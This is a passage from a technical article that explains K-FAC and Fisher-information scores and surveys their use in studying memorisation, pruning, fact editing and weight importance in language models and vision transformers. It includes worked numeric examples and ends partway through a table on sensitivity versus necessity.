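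A layer multiplies its incoming activations $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get $s=Wa$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $s$. Changing the weight $W_{ij}$ changes $s_i$ at the rate $a_j$, so the derivative for that weight is $g_ia_j$. The Fisher entry for two weights, $W_{ij}$ and $W_{kl}$, is the average product of their derivatives:

$$\mathbb E[g_ia_j\,g_ka_l]=\mathbb E[(g_ig_k)(a_ja_l)].$$

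K-FAC replaces this average of a product with a product of averages:

$$\mathbb E[(g_ig_k)(a_ja_l)]\approx\mathbb E[g_ig_k]\,\mathbb E[a_ja_l]=G_{ik}A_{jl}.$$

The matrix $A=\mathbb E[aa^\top]$ describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and $G=\mathbb E[gg^\top]$ does the same for the gradients at its output. The layer's Fisher matrix is approximated by the Kronecker product $G\otimes A$, which multiplies every entry of $G$ by every entry of $A$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the Fisher matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, while $A$ and $G$ together have 2 million.

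The eigenvectors are just as easy to get. If $v$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu$, and $u$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $uv^\top$ is an eigenvector of the approximate Fisher matrix with eigenvalue $\lambda\mu$. This eigenvector has the same shape as $W$. Applied to an input, it outputs $u$ scaled by the input's component along $v$.

Martens and Grosse call the replacement a "major approximation" and doubt that it would be exact under realistic assumptions. It is exact in the two-weight example, which has only one input. It is inaccurate when large activations tend to occur with unusually large or small gradients. Suppose a weight's incoming activation is 1 on half the inputs and 3 on the other half. The average squared output gradient is 0.25 on the first half and 0.01 on the second, where the network is confident. The weight's true Fisher value is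 $(0.25+0.09)/2=0.17$, but K-FAC gives $5\times0.13=0.65$, almost four times as much. Still, Martens and Grosse found that K-FAC reproduced the coarse structure of the exact matrix on a small digit classifier.

### Memorised text in the flat directions

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used K-FAC to study memorisation, mainly in OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data is public. They counted a training passage as memorised if the model could continue the passage's first 64 tokens with exactly the next 48.

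They used about 20 million tokens to compute $A$ and $G$ for the weight matrices in the model's MLPs, the fully connected parts of a transformer. They sampled the labels from the model's own predictions, so $G$ is based on the true Fisher rather than the empirical one. Then they ordered the eigenvectors from steep to flat and measured how strongly memorised text and other text activated the eigenvectors in each part of that order.

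At the input to layer 22's MLP, the flattest half responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text, and the steepest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. The differences for the bands in between followed the order of steepness. Merullo and colleagues included gradient information when ranking the directions, but used only the input directions $v$ to measure the responses. The result shows which parts of the input differ between the two kinds of text, but doesn't test the output directions $u$.

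They saw a larger difference in vision transformers, image classifiers built like language models. They trained one with 86 million parameters on ImageNet after giving 10% of the training images random labels, which a network can only memorise. In the last layer, the steepest tenth responded more than twice as strongly to correctly labelled images as to mislabelled ones. In other networks, stronger weight decay generally made this separation clearer.

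### Removing the flat components

To test whether the flat directions matter for recitation, Merullo and colleagues removed them. They rewrote each weight matrix as a sum of eigenvectors,

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top,\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top Wv_j,$$

sorted the terms by $\lambda_i\mu_j$, and kept the steepest until their eigenvalues made up 60% of the total. They set the remaining coefficients to zero. In the 7B model, they edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25.

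Keeping 60% of the curvature can mean keeping far fewer than 60% of the components. If the eigenvalues are 9 and 1 for $A$ and 4 and 1 for $G$, the four products are 36, 9, 4 and 1. The largest is 72% of the total, so the edit would remove the other three.

Ranking by $\lambda_i\mu_j$ ignores the coefficients $C_{ij}$, much as ranking single weights by diagonal Fisher alone ignores their size. Removing a component raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda_i\mu_jC_{ij}^2$, so this ranking would be a poor way to find the components whose removal does the least damage. It makes more sense for Merullo and colleagues, who wanted to know what the flat directions do, however large their coefficients are.

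They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that removes single weights. BalancedSubnet learns which weights to remove from examples of memorised text, while trying to keep the loss low on other text. They also tried an edit based on singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits each weight matrix into components ordered by size and uses no data or gradients. The table gives the share of memorised passages that the models still recited exactly. The quotations are a separate set that none of the methods used.

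| Model and edit | Training passages recited | Historical quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
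| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

All three methods suppressed the kind of passage that Merullo and colleagues had used to tune them. On the quotations, removing directions worked much better than removing single weights. BalancedSubnet also damaged the text more visibly, and after many memorised prompts the edited model just repeated the word "measure".

The comparison is less favourable to Fisher information in particular. On the 7B model, the SVD edit did almost as well as K-FAC without using curvature, and had slightly lower perplexity. On the 1B model, K-FAC suppressed more quotations than either alternative, but had higher perplexity than BalancedSubnet. K-FAC doesn't need memorised text to compute its directions, but Merullo and colleagues used some to choose which layers to edit.

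Curvature made more difference in the vision transformer. Both K-FAC and SVD cut the share of mislabelled training images that received their memorised labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. The network then labelled 66.5% of these images correctly with K-FAC and 58.9% with SVD. Validation accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with K-FAC and to 67.8% with SVD.

The edits also left some memorized text in the model. When Merullo and colleagues changed the position of the prompts, the average length of exactly recited text rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens for the K-FAC edit and from 4.6 to 9.8 for BalancedSubnet.

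### Arithmetic, facts and logic

The K-FAC edit affected some abilities far more than others. Merullo and colleagues grouped the benchmarks by type. The edited 7B model's accuracy was 95 to 106% of the original model's on logical reasoning, 93 to 99% on questions that came with a source text, 74 to 86% on facts it had to recall, and 66 to 74% on mathematics. The table shows accuracy on some of the individual tests.

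| Test | Unedited | K-FAC | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Trivia, with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Trivia, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Facts about entities (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |

BalancedSubnet did less damage to arithmetic and recalled facts than the K-FAC edit, despite a similar perplexity. Suppressing memorised passages therefore does not inevitably cause these losses, which suggests that they come from something particular about the flat directions that K-FAC removed.

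The damage could be very specific. In one problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as the original had, but wrote that $20+80+160$ is 220 instead of 260. On a harder set of multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but stayed at about 26% in computer science. Accuracy changed little on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on companies' chief executives.

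How strongly a task activated the flat directions also roughly predicted how much performance on it would drop. Memorised text activated them about 1.6 times as strongly as a set of science questions on which performance barely dropped, while simple arithmetic was closer to memorised text. Merullo and colleagues point out that the flat directions might contain precise mechanisms that only calculation needs, so this result doesn't show that the model memorised its answers to arithmetic problems.

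### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier research linked memorisation to sharp curvature, but it measured curvature for single examples. K-FAC averages curvature over a dataset, and memorised text appears in the flat directions of that average.

Suppose a network has memorised one of 1,000 examples using a direction that no other example uses. The curvature in this direction is 100 for the memorised example and 0 for the rest, so the average is $100/1000=0.1$. Another direction, which all the examples rely on, has a curvature of 1 for each of them, so its average is also 1. The memorised direction therefore has a tenth of the shared direction's average curvature, even though its curvature is 100 times as large for the memorised example.

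Merullo and colleagues write that such individual directions "largely cancel" in the average. Fisher values are never negative, though, so averaging dilutes these directions rather than cancelling them. High confidence may also contribute, since even a memorised example adds little to the Fisher matrix if the network is almost certain of the next token.

A low average Fisher value therefore doesn't show that a direction is unimportant, because a few inputs may depend on it entirely. Guidetti, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models*, draw a similar distinction for formulas fitted to data. They assess each parameter on its sensitivity and on how close the fit is to a simpler formula, such as one where the parameter is zero. A flat direction can still contribute slightly to the fit, while a steep one may be removable because its fitted coefficient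 is already close to zero. To test whether a parameter could be zero, they use twice the Optimal Brain Surgeon score, with the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian. They accept a simplification only if the refitted formula also predicts held-out data well.

Some methods for editing language models change weights only along flat directions, aiming to preserve the model's other abilities. *CrispEdit* (2026) does this when adding new facts, using K-FAC to identify the flat directions. *CurvDelta* (2026) does the same for learning new tasks and for unlearning, and reports better trade-offs than the methods it compares against. The approach is reasonable for abilities that are well covered by the data used to compute the Fisher matrix. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest checking rare facts and arithmetic separately, because an edit could damage them even if it stays within directions that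 look flat.

Another option is not to average in the first place. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, approximate each example's Fisher matrix with a shared set of directions $h_j$:

$$F_x\approx\sum_j c_{xj}\,h_jh_j^\top,\qquad c_{xj}\ge0.$$

The coefficients $c_{xj}$ measure how much each direction matters for example $x$. A direction that matters for 1% of the examples can have large coefficients for those examples and zero coefficients for the rest. Matena and Raffel scale every $F_x$ to the same size, because otherwise a few unusual examples with very large matrices would dominate.

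They applied this to a language model with 360 million parameters and found that many of the directions corresponded to recognisable rules of thumb. Moving the parameters along a direction disrupted the model's predictions on the examples that relied on it. However, the method is limited in how rarely used a direction it can find. On a set of trivia questions, they fitted 2,048 directions to 133,838 examples, so a single memorised answer would be unlikely to get its own direction.

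### Interactions between layers

Merullo and colleagues' K-FAC analysis covers interactions within a weight matrix but not between layers. *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov, 2026) estimates interactions between layers in four language models, from OPT-350M to Qwen2.5-7B. It approximates the Fisher matrix with a sum of Kronecker products and computes the diagonal separately.

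The approximate matrices have large off-diagonal entries. Many of these link the MLPs to the value projections, the attention weights that determine what information one token passes to another. To check whether the entries reflect real interactions, Yusupov and colleagues damaged types of layers separately and in pairs, by rounding their weights to 4 bits or setting half of them to zero. For layer types $P$ and $Q$, they calculated

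$$D(P,Q)=\Delta(P\text{ and }Q)-\Delta(P)-\Delta(Q),$$

where $\Delta$ is the rise in perplexity. A positive value means that damaging both is worse than the separate results would suggest, as can happen when either of two redundant parts can do the other's job. Among pairs of attention and MLP layers, the largest differences involved the value projections, matching the approximate Fisher matrices.

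This evidence is weaker than it looks because $D$ is calculated from perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. $D$ can therefore be positive even if the increases in loss add up. Suppose the original perplexity is 20 and damaging either layer type alone doubles it. If the increases in loss add up, damaging both raises perplexity to 80, a rise of 60, while the two separate rises total 40. The extra 20 comes entirely from using perplexity, and this excess is largest for pairs of layers that are each sensitive alone. Calculating $D$ from the loss would avoid this problem.

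In a second experiment, which doesn't rely on that subtraction, Yusupov and colleagues damaged all the MLP weights and then fine-tuned one type of attention weight at a time. Fine-tuning the value projections restored the most performance, while the query and key projections, which determine where attention goes, helped little. This fits the pattern in the off-diagonal entries, although the value projections might also be easier to adapt for other reasons.

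The approximation is rough. On a network with about 8,000 parameters, small enough to compute the exact Hessian, its best version reached an $R^2$ of 42.3%. The approximation also uses the empirical Fisher and sums gradients over each batch before multiplying them, so it mixes the average gradient with the variation between examples.

The output projections, which pass the result of attention to the rest of the network, were an exception. Their approximate Fisher values were low in all four models, yet damaging them together with the MLPs raised perplexity considerably. Yusupov and colleagues suggest that the damage disturbs a few unusually large activations, an effect too large for a local approximation to capture.

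Martens and Grosse provided earlier evidence that these interactions matter. They described the curvature of neural networks as highly non-diagonal and noted that training methods that account for this usually need about 100 updates, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for methods that use only a diagonal approximation.

### Eigenvectors depend on scale

Working with directions avoids the errors that come from ignoring interactions, but the results still depend on how the weights are scaled. In the earlier network with one ReLU unit, the logit responds equally to the incoming and outgoing weights, so the steepest direction is $(1,1)$. After the same tenfold rescaling, it becomes $(0.1,10)$, which lies almost entirely along the outgoing weight, and its eigenvalue rises from 0.5 to 25.

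This happens because eigenvectors compare changes of the same length, and rescaling the parameters alters those lengths. The flat direction with eigenvalue zero is more robust because its coordinates change from $(1,-1)$ to $(10,-0.1)$, which describes the same change to the network in the new units.

Merullo and colleagues' ordering has the same weakness. In OLMo-2's MLPs, we can multiply one row of the "up" matrix by 10 and divide the matching column of the "down" matrix by 10 without changing the MLP's output. This shrinks the gradients at that row's output, so some components could fall below the ranking's cut-off. During training, however, weight decay favours balanced scales, which may help explain why the ordering is informative in practice.

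### Measuring activations by their effect

Two papers from 2026 look for more stable quantities in the activations. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, measures a change $\delta$ in a layer's activations by how far it moves the model's predictions, which is about $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top M\,\delta$. The matrix $M$ has the same form as the input Fisher matrix, with activations in place of pixels. In the network with one ReLU unit, the unit's activation is 1 before the rescaling and 10 after it. Raising the activation by 10% therefore adds 0.1 before the rescaling and 1 after it, but both changes move the predictions by a divergence of about 0.00125. A distance that ignores the rest of the network would make the second change ten times larger.

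Picozzi tested the formula on 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, using 11 language models. The median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, and the ratios ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The changes were small, and the formula should work well for small changes.

The eigenvectors of $M$ depend on scale, even though the size of a given change does not. Methods that use $M$ to choose a steering direction also depend on scale, because they usually add a small matrix to $M$ to keep the calculation stable. Picozzi found that the direction stays the same only if this matrix is rescaled along with the activations.

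Picozzi also compared models by measuring the distances between their predictions for a shared set of texts. Across ten models, these distances had an average rank correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between activations in the middle layers. The correlation is higher for predictions partly because good language models make similar predictions, and it doesn't show that they arrive at them in the same way.

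Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, look for directions in the activations that carry meaning. They make two sets of variations on an input, one that preserves its meaning and one that changes it, and average the Fisher matrix over each set. Then they look for directions $v$ with a large ratio

$$\frac{v^\top F_{\text{changed}}\,v}{v^\top F_{\text{preserved}}\,v}.$$

Rescaling the activations affects both parts of the ratio equally, so it doesn't alter which changes score highest. In practice, Tanvir and Zhong add a small constant to the diagonal of the lower matrix, which brings back some dependence on scale. They report that in both language and vision models, their directions separate changes of meaning from changes of wording or appearance better than directions based on how much the activations vary.

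### Breaking weights into parts

Flat directions are also the starting point for a more ambitious project, which is to divide a network's weights into parts that each do one job. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks are hard to understand partly because many different settings of the parameters compute the same function. They identify three structures that allow this:

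- The activations in a layer may satisfy a fixed linear relation on all the data. In the two-weight example, the input satisfies $2x_1-x_2=0$, which is why the direction $(2,-1)$ is flat.
- The gradients that reach a layer from later layers may satisfy such a relation, so that nothing later responds to some combination of the layer's outputs.
- Several ReLU units may switch on and off for the same inputs. Their weights can then mix in certain ways, provided that the next layer undoes the mixing.

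The first two structures correspond to zero eigenvalues of $A$ and $G$ in K-FAC. But the loss can still change along a direction with a zero eigenvalue. For example, a loss of $w^4$ has no curvature at $w=0$ but rises as $w$ moves away from 0. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore count parameters by how quickly the region of low loss shrinks as the permitted loss gets smaller. An ordinary curved direction counts as one parameter, a direction like $w^4$ as half a parameter, and a direction along which the loss stays constant as none.

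They proposed rewriting each layer's activations to remove the redundant directions. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) reports that this worked on small networks trained for modular addition and image classification. It didn't work well on two small language models, where the resulting parts still interacted densely and were no easier to interpret than ordinary principal components.

Later methods look for directions that matter on some inputs but not on others, which suits cases like memorised text better. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) splits the weights into components so that each input needs as few of them as possible. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) compute gradients that show how the parameters would have to change to move one example's output towards another's. They then learn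 a set of directions so that each gradient can be reconstructed from only a few of them. In a toy network that represented five features with two hidden units, they recovered one direction for each feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%. Moving the parameters along a direction mainly affected the inputs that contained its feature.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the idea to a complete language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple components $uv^\top$, the same form as K-FAC's eigenvectors. Unlike those eigenvectors, the components don't have to be at right angles, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. The method learns which components are necessary for each input. An adversarial search then looks for the combination of supposedly unnecessary components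 whose removal does the most damage, and training adjusts the components to reduce that damage.

That search directly addresses the problem in the two-weight example because it tests removals in combination. It also tests them on individual inputs, so averaging doesn't hide a component that matters for only a few passages. The researchers used the components to manually edit how the model predicts emotions, but they describe this as a proof of concept.

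Learned components have their own drawback, because many different sets of them can add up to the same weights. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) narrow the choice by tying each component to the activation features it reads or writes. This let them apply the approach to Qwen-3-8B, a much larger model, and recover parts of a well-studied mechanism that language models use to identify which person a sentence refers to.

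## What have these scores revealed about large language models?

In large language models, Fisher and gradient scores have mostly revealed which weights or components do unusual damage when changed. Engineers have used the same scores to compress and edit models with fewer side effects. The most complete explanation of a single prediction so far comes from a much smaller, one-layer model.

### A few thousand weights that break a model

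Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, score each weight $\theta_i$ by

$$\mathrm{WAG}_i=-\theta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

This score has the same magnitude as the gradient times the weight, which is the Taylor score of a single weight. Datta and colleagues keep the sign and rank the weights of all the attention and MLP layers together, whereas the 2017 Taylor score drops the sign, applies to whole feature maps and normalises by layer.

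Raising a weight by 1% lowers the loss by about 0.01 times its WAG score. Removing the weight is a change of $-100\%$, so it should raise the loss by about its score. Removing the weights with the most negative scores should therefore lower the loss.

Datta and colleagues trained Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B on coding, mathematics or commonsense tasks. They then zeroed the weights with the lowest, highest or largest absolute scores, at most about two per million. Llama3.2-3B's performance fell to nearly zero on most tests after it lost about 1,500 of its 3 billion weights. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by size or gradient alone did not consistently make the models collapse.

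In one problem, Greg and his three younger siblings split $20 equally. Without the 8,000 weights that had the largest absolute scores, Qwen3-4B only repeated the word "Greg". Without the 8,000 weights that had the most negative scores, it wrote fluently but divided by three instead of four. It still gave the right answer when 8,000 weights chosen by size or gradient were removed instead.

Removing the most negative weights also made the models collapse, although the score predicts an improvement. The score leaves out the second-order term, which can outweigh the score itself when a weight is deleted. It also leaves out the interactions between thousands of deleted weights. Datta and colleagues prove that their scores give the direction in which small relative changes raise the loss fastest, but the proof doesn't cover deletion.

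For every task, most of the selected weights were in the last layers. One of the last layers of Gemma3-12B held as many as 6,665 of them, about 0.003% of that layer's weights. The average absolute score, however, was highest in the early to middle layers.

These experiments identify weights that the models are extremely sensitive to, but they don't explain how the models solve mathematics problems. A model that can only repeat "Greg" has lost much more than the ability to do arithmetic. To connect the weights with one ability, we would need to see that removing them leaves other abilities intact.

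Datta and colleagues also used the scores for engineering, with modest gains. They rounded most of a model's weights to 4 bits and kept the highest-scoring 5% or 10% of weight groups at 16 bits. Llama3.2-3B then averaged 35.2% on coding problems, compared with 34.8% when the groups were chosen by an Optimal Brain Surgeon score, 29.7% by weight size and 29.2% at random. The lead over Optimal Brain Surgeon is smaller than the standard error of 1.6 points. They also made models forget chosen facts by updating only the 75% of layers that ranked highest. This worked better than updating every layer, but they didn't test randomly chosen layers, so the gain may come simply from changing fewer layers.

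### Weights that matter and weights that help

A weight can have a strong effect on a model's predictions and still make them worse. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, measure the size of the effect and its benefit separately in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code.

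They score virtual weights instead of parameters. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one unit on another, where the units are input tokens, positions, output tokens and 4,096 learned features that stand in for the MLP's neurons. For example, the virtual weight from the input token "IN" to the output token "E" is how much "IN" adds to the logit of "E" without going through attention or the MLP. Multiplying the model's matrices together gives all of the virtual weights, about 331 million.

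The model can't set each virtual weight independently, because all 16.8 million direct weights from the 4,096 input tokens to the 4,096 output tokens come from two matrices with 2.1 million entries in total. Making the useful ones large therefore makes some others large by accident. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

Their first measure, effectiveness, estimates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight. It measures size only and is never negative. For a virtual weight $w$ that adds $sw$ to the logit of token $j$, it is

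$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb E\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activity of the source unit and $p_j$ the probability the model gives to token $j$. This is the Fisher pruning score of a virtual weight, calculated with the true Fisher value instead of the empirical one.

Helpfulness is a signed average, the mean change in loss when the weight is absent. A positive value means that the weight helps. For the same kind of weight, the change on one prediction is exactly

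$$\log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big)+sw\,c_j,$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if $j$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token that has a probability of 0.01. Its effectiveness is about 0.005, regardless of how often the token is correct. Removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.006 when the token is wrong and raises it by 0.994 when the token is correct. The weight therefore helps if the token is correct more than about 0.6% of the time, and harms otherwise.

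### How the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE"

In Turner and colleagues' main example, the model is given "ACETYLCHOLIN", which ends with the token "IN", and correctly predicts "E". Three paths contribute to the prediction. The direct path scores "Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION". But all three give "E" a fairly high score, so it comes first when the model adds the scores together.

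The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token is the one to "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only do harm. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of weight moves "utions" far down the list and puts "E" second, behind "T".

This explains part of a behaviour by showing how the paths combine to produce "E", and that one of the model's largest weights is an accident that other contributions outweigh. The evidence on harm is also direct, because helpfulness measures the effect of removing a weight.

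Effectiveness also helped explain a feature that is active on line breaks in code. The feature's largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but a second set of position inputs, received through attention, nearly cancels the first, so position matters less than those weights suggest. The weights with the highest effectiveness come from spaces and line breaks. The weight from line breaks is weakly positive and those from spaces are strongly negative, so the feature needs much more input from attention to become active at a space. As a result, it responds to the surrounding code mainly at line breaks.

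Effectiveness doesn't always separate helpful weights from harmful ones. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were helpful, but those of medium effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful. For a feature that responds to French word endings, some of the more effective weights were harmful.

Turner and colleagues also removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. The original loss was 3.38.

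| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

This did much less damage than removing the smallest virtual weights first. But 15% of the virtual weights is still about 50 million, far too many to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but even that is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They doubt that a better score would solve this and suggest looking for different units. Helpfulness also takes a lot of computation to measure, which is one reason they chose such a small model.

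### Where Fisher information concentrates

Summing Fisher values over whole groups of layers gives a much coarser picture. In *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026) compared models trained on English Wikipedia with models trained on plant DNA. All were BERT models, which are transformers that learn to fill in hidden tokens, with 90 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained five models on text and ten on DNA, five for each of two ways of splitting DNA into tokens.

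Rochkoulets and colleagues computed the diagonal of the empirical Fisher for text and DNA models on 100,000 unseen samples, then summed it separately over the embeddings, the transformer layers and the output head. In the text models, most of the total was in the transformer layers, which combine information from different tokens. In the DNA models, most of it was in the embeddings, which represent each token separately. They suggest that the DNA models fail to use relationships between tokens, which might explain why such models often do poorly on biological tasks.

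The result shows where the models are sensitive, but the explanation is only a suggestion. The gradient for an embedding passes through the transformer layers, so a large value there doesn't show that those layers do nothing. By default, BERT's output layer also shares its weights with the token embeddings, so some of the embeddings' Fisher value may come from scoring the possible answers. The DNA models' predictions of those answers were much less confident, close to uniform. Rochkoulets and colleagues didn't test how much worse the DNA models would perform with attention disabled.

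Shalev-Merin (2026), in *Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning*, used Fisher values to choose between attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each combine information from different positions. The model tested was a small vision transformer, not a language model, and it learned five image tasks in turn, each with two CIFAR-10 classes. All 12 heads in each layer contributed to its predictions, but after the first task, training gradients could pass through only six of them.

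Shalev-Merin measured recovery on a scale from 0%, the accuracy with gradients through one head, to 100%, the accuracy with gradients through all 12. Choosing the six heads with the highest Fisher values after the first task gave 95.3% recovery, compared with 77.5% for random heads and 71.0% for the six with the lowest values. The six highest beat the six lowest in all five runs. In related runs, accuracy was 39.8% with all heads and 33.0% with one, so the six highest heads' lead over random heads corresponds to only about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy.

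The timing of the measurement mattered more. Choosing heads by Fisher values measured after the first task gave a recovery of 81.6% on the last three tasks. Values measured after the second task gave 45.5%, worse than the 50.9% for random heads. Shalev-Merin attributes this to the later values fitting the second task too closely. Another possible reason is that the random choice changed on every pass, so every head received some training, while the Fisher choice stayed fixed.

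Fisher selection also failed in a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. Recovery was 78.8% with the highest-ranked units, 79.4% with the lowest-ranked, and 88.7% with randomly selected units. In the transformer, Fisher values located heads that were useful for further training, but they don't show what those heads do.

### Changing a fact with fewer side effects

Someone who edits a fact in a language model wants to change one answer and leave the others alone. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, use Fisher values to decide which weights should move. They choose the change $\Delta$ to a weight matrix that minimises

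$$\lVert\Delta K_1-E\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta K_p\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\Delta_{ij}^2.$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the layer's inputs for prompts about the new facts, and $E$ is the change in output that the new answers require. The second term protects earlier edits, whose inputs are in $K_p$. The last term estimates how far the edit would move the model's other predictions, using only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. It uses the squared change in each weight where the Fisher pruning score uses the squared weight, because editing doesn't set weights to zero.

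Suppose two weights receive the same input of 1 and must together raise the output by 1. If their Fisher values are 1 and 9, the edit with the lowest penalty changes them by 0.9 and 0.1. Its penalty is 0.9, compared with 2.5 for changing each by 0.5.

Yang and colleagues computed the empirical Fisher from 1,000 multiple-choice questions and edited layers 4 to 8 of three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They made about 1,000 edits in sequence, such as changing a person's native language. To check whether the Fisher values mattered, they replaced some or all of them in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows how often the model preferred the right answer.

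| Penalty on each weight | New fact | New fact, reworded | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher values | 99.9% | 90.9% | 75.7% |
| Highest 1% of values replaced by the median | 99.5% | 90.9% | 74.0% |
| All but the highest 10% replaced by the median | 99.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% |
| Same for every weight | 99.9% | 91.0% | 72.2% |

The Fisher values made little difference to learning the new facts, but they helped protect neighbouring facts. Much of that protection came from a small share of the weights. This is evidence that the Fisher diagonal locates weights that other answers depend on, although it doesn't show where a fact is stored or how the model retrieves it.

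The practical gain is less certain, because these figures come from one order of edits. When Yang and colleagues reshuffled the edits three times, FisherEdit averaged 73.9% accuracy on neighbouring facts, against 73.8% for AlphaEdit, the strongest competing method. FisherEdit's advantage was larger on reworded prompts, at 92.7% against 90.2%.

The Fisher ranking changed little during editing. After 1,000 edits, its rank correlation with the original ranking was between 0.86 and 0.90 in the edited layers, and 72 to 75% of the weights originally in the top tenth were still in it. Recomputing the Fisher values after each batch of 100 edits slightly worsened the results.

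### Rankings before and after pruning

Pruning disturbs the rankings more. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) removed attention heads and MLP channels from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They scored each component by summing the absolute value of gradient times weight over all its weights. For comparison, they computed each component's empirical Fisher without multiplying by the squared weights.

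They then scored the surviving components again and compared the two rankings within each layer. The rank correlation was 0.95 to 0.98 with 10% pruned, but 0.69 to 0.77 with 50% pruned. The Taylor and Fisher scores showed the same pattern. This supports Molchanov and colleagues' practice of rescoring after each removal, since a score from the full network becomes a poorer guide as more of the network is pruned.

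Components in the top and bottom fifths were more likely to stay there than those in the middle were to stay in theirs. Random changes would produce some of this pattern, because a component in the middle can leave its fifth in either direction, while one at the top can only move down. A stable ranking also doesn't show that the score was right.

The data used for scoring strongly affected how well a pruned model could do mathematics. An unpruned Llama model solved 72.3% of a set of school mathematics problems. After Salim and colleagues removed 10% of its prunable components using scores from 32 mathematics problems, it still solved 70.8%. When they used 32 passages from books instead, it solved only 18.7%. The two pruned models performed about equally well at following instructions (70.9% and 70.2%) and answering general questions, so the loss was specific to mathematics.

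This locates components that the model needs for mathematics but that look unimportant on ordinary prose, which fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that arithmetic depends on directions that are flat on general text. It doesn't explain what the components compute, and some of the wrong answers may come from trouble writing out a solution. When Salim and colleagues removed half of the components, 27% of the responses to the mathematics problems were repetitive or incoherent, compared with 0.3% before pruning.

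## Does a high score show that a parameter causes the behaviour?

A high gradient or Fisher score shows that a small change to a parameter would noticeably change the network's loss or predictions. This is a causal claim, but only about small changes. It doesn't establish that removing the parameter would change the behaviour, or what the parameter contributes.

### Sensitivity, removal, necessity and sufficiency

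Two tiny networks illustrate the difference between these claims. In each, units A and B have activations $a$ and $b$, both currently 1. The "either" network outputs $\min(a+b,1)$, so one active unit is enough to produce an output of 1. The "both" network outputs $\max(a+b-1,0)$, so it needs both units to be active.

| | "Either" network | "Both" network |
|---|---|---|
| Output now | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient with respect to A | 0 | 1 |
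| Output without A | 1 | 0 |
| Output with A alone | 1 | 0 |
| Output with neither unit | 0 | 0 |

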